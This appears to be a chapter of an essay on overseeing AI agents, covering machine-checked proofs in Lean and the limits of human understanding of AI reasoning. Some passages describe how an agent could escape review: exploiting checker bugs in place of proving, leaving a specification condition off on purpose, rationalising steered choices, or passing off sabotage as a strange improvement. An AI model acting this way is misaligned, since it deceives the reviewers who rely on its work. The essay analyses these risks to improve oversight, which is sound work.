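Lean treats a proof as an object whose type is the statement it proves, much as a programming language treats 7 as an object of the type "whole number". A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose the bank has two such functions:

f: from "this payment is foreign" to "this payment needs approval"

g: from "this payment needs approval" to "a manager will see this payment"

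If p is a proof that the payment is foreign, then f(p) is a proof that it needs approval, and g(f(p)) is a proof that a manager will see it. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, confirms that f accepts p and that g accepts the result. It would reject f(g(p)), because g takes a proof that the payment needs approval, and p proves only that the payment is foreign. A proof of a hard theorem consists of a huge number of such pieces. Authors save work by using Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

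Unlike debate, proof checking needs no opponent to find a faulty step, because the kernel checks every step. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. To rely on the theorem, a person has to trust the kernel and understand the statement, but doesn't have to read the proof.

The kernel may have bugs, though. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that researchers found a brief spate of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to. The usual protection is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

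### From twenty work-years to eleven days

Hales proved in 1998 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not check all the computations (Fukui 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). Hales and others therefore wrote a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines.

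In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. On average, Claude wrote more than twice the length of Hales's formal proof each day. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof, and that Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.

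A month later OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In the post, Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority, since he has not convinced himself that they are true. He is right that most readers rely on other people's software. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, which they can't do with an expert's opinion.

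In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that most of OpenAI's written explanations were impenetrable and that some differed from the accompanying Lean code. They also describe how a company called Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formal proof that a team of mathematicians had been working on. The AI-written code was correct, but people who wanted to build on it could not use it. The team tried to clean it up, found this more trouble than it was worth, and wrote its own version with AI help.

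### Why people still have to read the statement

Buzzard gives an example of how a formal statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem seems to say that

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The mistake would soon be noticed, because no proof of a false statement can pass the kernel. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be true, and the kernel will then accept a proof of it.

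One of OpenAI's papers offers a proof of the whole of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. The Lean proof is correct, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that the kernel had checked the conjecture, though OpenAI never said so. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem.

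A computer can confirm that two formal statements match, but someone has to judge whether a formal statement means what people intend, which can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills hundreds of articles. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof gives some assurance that the statement isn't false, but much less that it isn't weaker than the intended theorem.

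Definitions that appear only inside a proof can't change what the final theorem says. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out in November 2026, a manuscript by J. L. Nielsen argued that it was invalid because some definitions in it were trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds with an audit of the code. The objection fails because those definitions appear only inside the proof. If one had been too weak for its purpose, a later step would have failed the kernel's check.

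### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Mathlib had defined the hypothesis before anyone proved it. In ordinary notation, the definition is

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½

for every complex number s. The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros that mathematicians have always set aside. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

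On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof written with Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, along with a four-page note. Someone reading a line a second would need about 4,800 hours to read all the Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

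1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

For the last check, people first exported the proof as plain data so that malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also listed every assumption behind the theorem and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Such a list would expose a cheat who added the desired conclusion as an axiom and then "proved" it in one line. The con-leche checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

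Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, each ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model had written the proof. Relying on that company's agent would be a weakness if theirs were the only checks, but other people repeated them, and Sutherland published the files so that anyone with a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory could do the same.

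The statement took more human judgement. Alpöge also proved a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions, and he had to state that generalisation himself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements, removing each clause to see what it rules out. In two of them, a "less than" sign excludes real zeros that lie elsewhere, so changing it to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false. An extra condition would have been harder to notice. If the definition had also limited the size of s, for example, it would have looked almost the same, but people might have been able to prove the resulting statement years ago by direct calculation.

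### Finding out why it is true

Alpöge published no paper because he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, according to Fukui. So even the person who had guided the work could not yet explain all of it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version was about 60,000 pages long. Other people began to reconstruct the argument, mostly with the help of AI systems.

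| Date (2026) | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | First independent checkers accept the proof | Four-page note |
| 21 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certify it | Rubinstein's guide, 164 pages |
| 22 November | | Second version, 265 pages |
| 25–26 November | Six checkers accept a proof of about 76,000 lines | The same proof in a longer, more readable edition |
| 2 December | | Holtz's short derivation |

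Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced the shorter proof with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its length as about 76,000 lines in the compact edition, which is enough for the machine, and 300,000 in the readable edition, which serves people better.

Mathematicians have learned the outline of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three steps. First, a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a bound throughout long stretches of numbers, which recur however far out one looks. Second, a zero to the right of the line where the real part is ½ would push the sum above that bound somewhere in one of those stretches, so none exists there. Third, apart from the zeros already set aside, the zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the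 left either.

The last two steps use well-understood methods, and the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein's guide reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the rest but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Certification took one day, but twelve days after the release these accounts still relied on the Lean proof for the part that makes the theorem true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Hundreds of mathematicians attended a lecture on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

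This gap between checking and understanding is new. When Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, other mathematicians checked it by writing long explanations of it, so by the time they were sure it was right, they also understood it. Now a machine can check a proof alone, and the proof goes unexplained until someone wants to explain it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a good explanation of why a result is true, as mathematicians have long done for new proofs.

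The gap also varies widely between results. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well people had understood them. Two concern equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had written a readable proof for one of these, while for the other the general strategy was clear but the paper still needed work. The proof concerning the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was the least understood of the three.

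### More papers than readers

Few results get as much attention as the Riemann proof. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post most new work on the preprint server arXiv, where moderators look it over. AI systems can now produce papers by the hundred, as OpenAI's release showed. If 40,000 papers of 8,000 words each arrived in a month, reading them all once would take about 140 people working full time at ordinary reading speed.

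A proof assistant could reduce this work by rejecting wrong proofs before they reached a reviewer. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers had to be withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code. Formal checking helped Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who believed he had solved an old problem about magic squares. A referee declined to search his long paper for the mistake it probably contained and suggested that he formalise it instead. He used AI coding agents to do this and found a claim that he had never proved. But a proof assistant can't help a moderator decide which of 40,000 correct papers would be worth reading.

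### Machine-checked software

The same method works for programs, because "this program never does X" is also a statement that someone can prove. For nearly all software, such proofs have long taken too much labor to be practical. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems that can write millions of lines of formal proof in days could greatly reduce that labor.

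This could spare the bank's reviewer a lot of reading. If the agents had to attach a proof to each of their 10,000 daily changes, a checker could reject every change whose proof failed. Its accuracy would not drop after half an hour or after a long run of approvals, as a human reviewer's can.

But a proof establishes only a specific property, under specific assumptions. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error, provided that it does one thing at a time and its input stays below a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or running several tasks at once. It also doesn't show that the program gives the right answers, since a program with no memory errors could still pay the wrong person. The proof is still useful, because memory errors are a common way for attackers to break into a system. But a reviewer learns little from the label "formally verified" until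 she knows what was proved and under what assumptions.

### Writing down what the bank wants

Suppose the bank wants a proof that its transfers are correct. Write b(i) for the balance of account i before a transfer and b′(i) for the balance afterwards. When a customer sends an amount x from account A to a different account B, the software should ensure that

b′(A) = b(A) − x

b′(B) = b(B) + x

b′(i) = b(i) for every other account i

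These three lines are stronger than the requirement that totals balance, which the software could meet by never moving any money. They look complete, and the reviewer could check them in a minute.

Suppose a foreign transfer goes through, but the confirmation gets lost and the software sends the money again. Each transfer satisfies all three conditions, so the agents could attach a correct proof to this software and the bank would still pay the recipient twice. The bank needs a fourth condition, that no request takes effect more than once.

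Once someone has written that condition, a proof of it covers every combination of currency, retry and holiday, including those no specialist would have thought to examine. This is the great advantage of proof over testing and planted faults. But someone has to think of the condition first. The agents could suggest conditions, and probably would suggest this one. An agent could also deliberately leave a condition off its list, and the reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

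Nobody can write the condition for some of what the bank wants, such as fair lending. A machine could check that the bank rejects applicants from every district at the same rate, or that it does so among applicants with equal incomes. But these two rules can conflict, and neither is quite what people mean by fair.

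## What explanation cannot bring within reach

When nobody can write down what the bank wants, the reviewer has to judge the agents' reasons herself, and someone has to explain those reasons to her. Some may be impossible for anyone to explain. A reason might be too long to take in, impossible to summarise, or dependent on concepts that a human mind can't form. If the agents' work is better than anything people could produce, she might not recognise it as good.

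### Reasons too long to take in

*On the intelligibility of the universe* (Chaitin, 2002) argues that comprehension is compression, because understanding many facts means deriving them from a few assumptions. A theory is then like a computer program whose output is the facts. A list of the facts also counts as a theory, but *The Halting Probability Omega* calls a theory useless if it is as complicated as the facts themselves.

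The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose a log records whether the agents held (1) or released (0) each of a million payments. If they held every second payment, a one-line program could print the whole log, so its complexity is tiny. If they tossed a coin each time, the shortest program would almost certainly be about as long as the log. (The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount.)

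Most long strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but the number of programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1

and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than *c* bits shorter than itself. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is fewer than one in a million.

The agents' decisions are not coin tosses, so their log probably has a shorter description. But if the reviewer finds no pattern in it, she can't conclude that there is none, because no program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose a program of a million bits could. A slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least a billion bits. That string would then have a description of little more than a million bits, which contradicts its complexity of at least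 a billion.

How long a reason could a person take in? At 10 bits per second, someone who spent 16 hours a day for 60 years absorbing information would receive

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 60 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁰ bits

A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits

Taking it all in would require more than 1,200 lifetimes.

This doesn't show that the model is beyond understanding, because weights are highly redundant. Engineers often round them to 4 bits with little loss of performance, which cuts the total to about 300 lifetimes. AlphaZero's weights have a far shorter description than that. It learned without human games, so if the training run was exactly repeatable, the rules of chess, the training program and the starting point of its random-number generator would determine every weight. An engineer could read all of that in a few weeks but would learn almost nothing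 about why AlphaZero gives up its queen in a particular position. A short description is therefore not enough for understanding if getting from it to the result takes a huge calculation.

The reviewer also needs only the information that bears on her decision.

| Time available | Bits at 10 per second |
|---|---|
| Three minutes, for one change | 1,800 |
| An eight-hour day | 288,000 |
| A year of 250 such days | 72 million |
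| 60 years at 16 hours a day | 12.6 billion |

The argument from length applies to a decision only if she doesn't have time to absorb even the shortest adequate reason for it. A checklist of 20 properties takes about 32 bits, which she can easily absorb in three minutes. A rule with 100,000 separate exceptions, learned from millions of payments, might take her more than a day. Nobody knows how many of a model's decisions depend on rules like that.

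### Outcomes that have no summary

Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, describes a different obstacle, computational irreducibility. In an irreducible process, the only general way to find out what will happen is to run every step. Adding 3 a million times is reducible, because anyone can multiply instead. One of Wolfram's examples of a process that seems to have no such shortcut is rule 30, which builds rows of cells from a single 1:

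```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Rule 30 determines each new cell from the three cells above it (left, middle and right). The new cell is 1 if the left cell is 0 and at least one of the others is 1, or if the left cell is 1 and both others are 0. The central column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no obvious pattern. Wolfram's principle is that nearly all processes above a very low threshold perform equally sophisticated computations, which would mean that a brain has no general way to work out even rule 30's results faster than by running the rule. The principle might not be true, as Wolfram concedes in *A New Kind of Science*.

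The left edge of the pattern is much easier. From the third row on, every row begins 1, 1, 0, and a few lines of reasoning prove it. Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of reducibility and argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. A proof that transfers never create money relies on such a pocket, since the property holds whatever else the software does. Irreducibility rules out a summary that answers every question about a system, but the question the reviewer cares about may still have a short answer.

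Language models can run irreducible computations. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) uses a simple machine that can run any program by reading two symbols at a time from a string and adding one or two to its end. With the right instructions, Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 carried out all 1,857 of the machine's rules correctly. Given unlimited text to work with, the model could therefore simulate any algorithm. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can predict what such a model would do with every possible prompt.

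However, Lewandowski and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights could do the same, once the researchers had found a suitable code for the symbols. Because untrained networks share this property, the theorem can't show how often a trained model's everyday decisions lack a shortcut.

### What experiments on real models suggest

How early a model's answer can be predicted can depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict two large models' final answers from their activations partway through their written reasoning. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes were accurate almost from the start, and stopping the models early saved up to 80 per cent of the text with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions began near chance and improved gradually as the models wrote, and stopping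 early saved only 30 per cent.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a similar result in school mathematics. Small models needed the later steps of a correct solution. When they saw only the first steps, their accuracy was about a twentieth of what it was with the whole solution.

Whether a step is necessary also depends on which model is making the prediction. On the recall questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the answers of a model with 671 billion weights early in its reasoning, while the answers of a related model with 1.5 billion weights became readable mainly in the second half. The larger model had probably stored facts that the smaller one had to work out.

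A model can also choose an action early. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. The researchers then altered the model's activations to push it towards the opposite choice, which worked in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new choice. A probe could therefore give the bank early warning of an action, even where the agent's account of it was unreliable.

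Tiny disturbances also make prediction harder. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, gave small models the same questions on 12 hardware set-ups and always took the most probable next token. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the total slightly. In one example, "know" and "have" were almost equally probable as the next word, so a rounding difference changed which one was chosen, and the two texts diverged from there. On a mathematics competition, one model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percentage points between set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the format used to store numbers, and 49 to 100 per cent of prompts produced different outputs.

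This is sensitivity rather than irreducibility, because the differences nearly vanished when Yuan and colleagues used more precise arithmetic. Even with the coarser arithmetic, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 percentage point on a larger set of mathematics problems. The reviewer might therefore know quite well how often an agent makes mistakes without being able to predict its exact words.

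The world outside the model can be just as sensitive. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that weather forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise add only ten days to the forecast. This limits a superintelligent system too. If the agents defended a plan with a detailed long-range forecast of a chaotic system, the reviewer would have good reason to doubt the forecast, even if she couldn't follow the calculation.

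Many odd behaviours have simple causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and measures what changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two of its inputs "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. A reviewer could understand that explanation in seconds. But the researchers excluded behaviour without a coherent cause, such as a heroine's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit to the prompt. They also note that the effects of some edits may be unpredictable without running the model.

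Explanations from the models themselves help somewhat. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked AI predictors how 18 models would answer slightly altered questions, with and without each model's explanation of its original answer. They measured the benefit as

(accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. Raising accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, would close 30 per cent of it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The study can't show how much of the remaining gap better explanations could close.

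The bank could also run the steps by letting the agents work on a copy of the payment system and seeing what happens. Irreducibility means this may take as long as the real work, and the copy won't include everything outside the bank that the agents' work affects.

### Concepts a human mind might not form

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that a mind can be closed to a property, meaning that it can't form the concepts needed to understand that property. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, and McGinn saw no reason why people should be free of such limits. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond their mental capacities. He gives the example of rats, which can learn many mazes but not one whose solution depends on prime numbers. If people have such limits and a superintelligent system has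 different ones, human reviewers might be unable to learn some of the system's concepts, however many examples they saw.

The physicist David Deutsch denies this. He holds that people are universal explainers who can understand anything that any other being can. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, he argues that the brain can run any program, so only speed and memory limit it, and technology can extend both. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might have brains adapted to concepts people can't grasp. Deutsch replies that such specialised equipment would itself be a computer, and that a device sending the same signals to a human brain would do the same job. He concedes that some problems would take longer to solve than the age of the universe.

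The first step of Deutsch's argument is sound if the person has enough paper. Before electronic computers, as Lewandowski and colleagues recount, people did calculations by following written instructions and using paper as memory. The reviewer could in principle work through an agent's decision in this way. A model that uses all of a trillion weights for each token performs about two trillion multiplications and additions per token. At one a second, without sleep, the first token would take her

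2 × 10¹² ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds a year) ≈ 63,000 years

She would then have one token and no idea why the model produced it. A person who can carry out every step of a program may still be unable to explain what it does. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imaginary person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese. Some critics replied that the person, the book and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, that wouldn't help the bank, because the reviewer herself has to decide.

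Deutsch could answer that the reviewer only needs more memory. But if the extra memory sits in a machine that also relates the pieces to one another, the machine may be doing the understanding. His claim is about what people could grasp with added hardware and as much time as they need, whereas the reviewer has three minutes and an ordinary brain. She cannot grasp a concept that would take her 10,000 years to learn, just as she cannot grasp one that is closed to her in McGinn's sense.

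It is hard to imagine evidence for strict closure, since anyone who could describe a concept closed to humans would already have begun to grasp it. Wolfram gives some examples that come close. People could fly helicopters, but they couldn't control quadcopters until computers took over most of the work. Most people also find combinators almost impenetrable. These are a notation that builds all of arithmetic from functions applied to other functions, and Wolfram suspects they are beyond anything that works like a brain. But the idea of a universal computer, which arose very late in history, is now quite easy to explain.

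Wolfram has also watched people learn the abstractions in his programming language. They usually spend months or years on particular cases before they can use the general idea, and then need more time before they can go on to the next level. If a machine concept rested on ten new levels of abstraction and each took a year to learn, a capable reviewer would need a decade to reach it, and the bank would probably have replaced the agents long before then.

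### Work better than its judges

The reviewer might give up on understanding the agents and score their results instead. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* explains why this can fail too. Suppose researchers in 1970 had measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. The method would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

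A simple calculation shows how far such scores can mislead. Suppose doctors sort scans into cancer and no cancer and get 90 per cent right. If an AI system gets a share *a* right and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it agrees with the doctors on a share

0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

A perfect system would score 90 per cent, while one that copied the doctors, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent. Training a system to raise this score would therefore teach it to repeat the doctors' errors.

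Later evidence can correct some of these scores. If the system found a tumour that no doctor could see, the tumour might become visible a year later, though Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check. Treatment recommendations are harder to check. If the system recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could settle the question, but doctors would first have to agree to give patients the drug.

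Chess avoids the problem because programs can play one another and the rules decide the winner. Mathematics largely avoids it too, since people can check a proof they could never have found. Manheim's conclusion that people probably won't know when AI surpasses them in most areas therefore seems too strong where rules or measurable outcomes can show which is better. People can also sometimes recognise good work they couldn't have produced, as some of the grandmasters did after studying AlphaZero's solutions. The problem remains for work such as lending policy or long-term strategy, where results arrive late and have many causes.

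A misleading score also creates a problem for oversight. A change that looks wrong to the reviewer might be an improvement she doesn't understand, or it might be sabotage. If she rejects every such change, the bank loses the improvements, but if she learns from experience that strange changes usually work, she becomes more likely to approve one meant to do harm.

### Which obstacle applies to which task

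| Task | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Confirming that transfers never create money | None of these |
| Explaining a decision that rests on thousands of exceptions | Length |
| Predicting the result of a long calculation | No shortcut |
| Forecasting a chaotic system far ahead | Sensitivity, which limits the machine too |
| Following a plan built on many layers of new concepts | Time to learn, and perhaps closure |
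| Judging a treatment that experts would reject | No reliable score |

People can sometimes check a result they cannot understand. By working through every possibility, computers have found chess endings in which one side can force a win that takes 50 moves or more, and experts can see no plan in some of them. Yet anyone who knows the rules can confirm the win by watching the computer play on to checkmate. A new lending policy might present the opposite problem. The reviewer could understand every sentence of the agents' argument for it and still not know, ten years later, whether it had done better than the policy it replaced.
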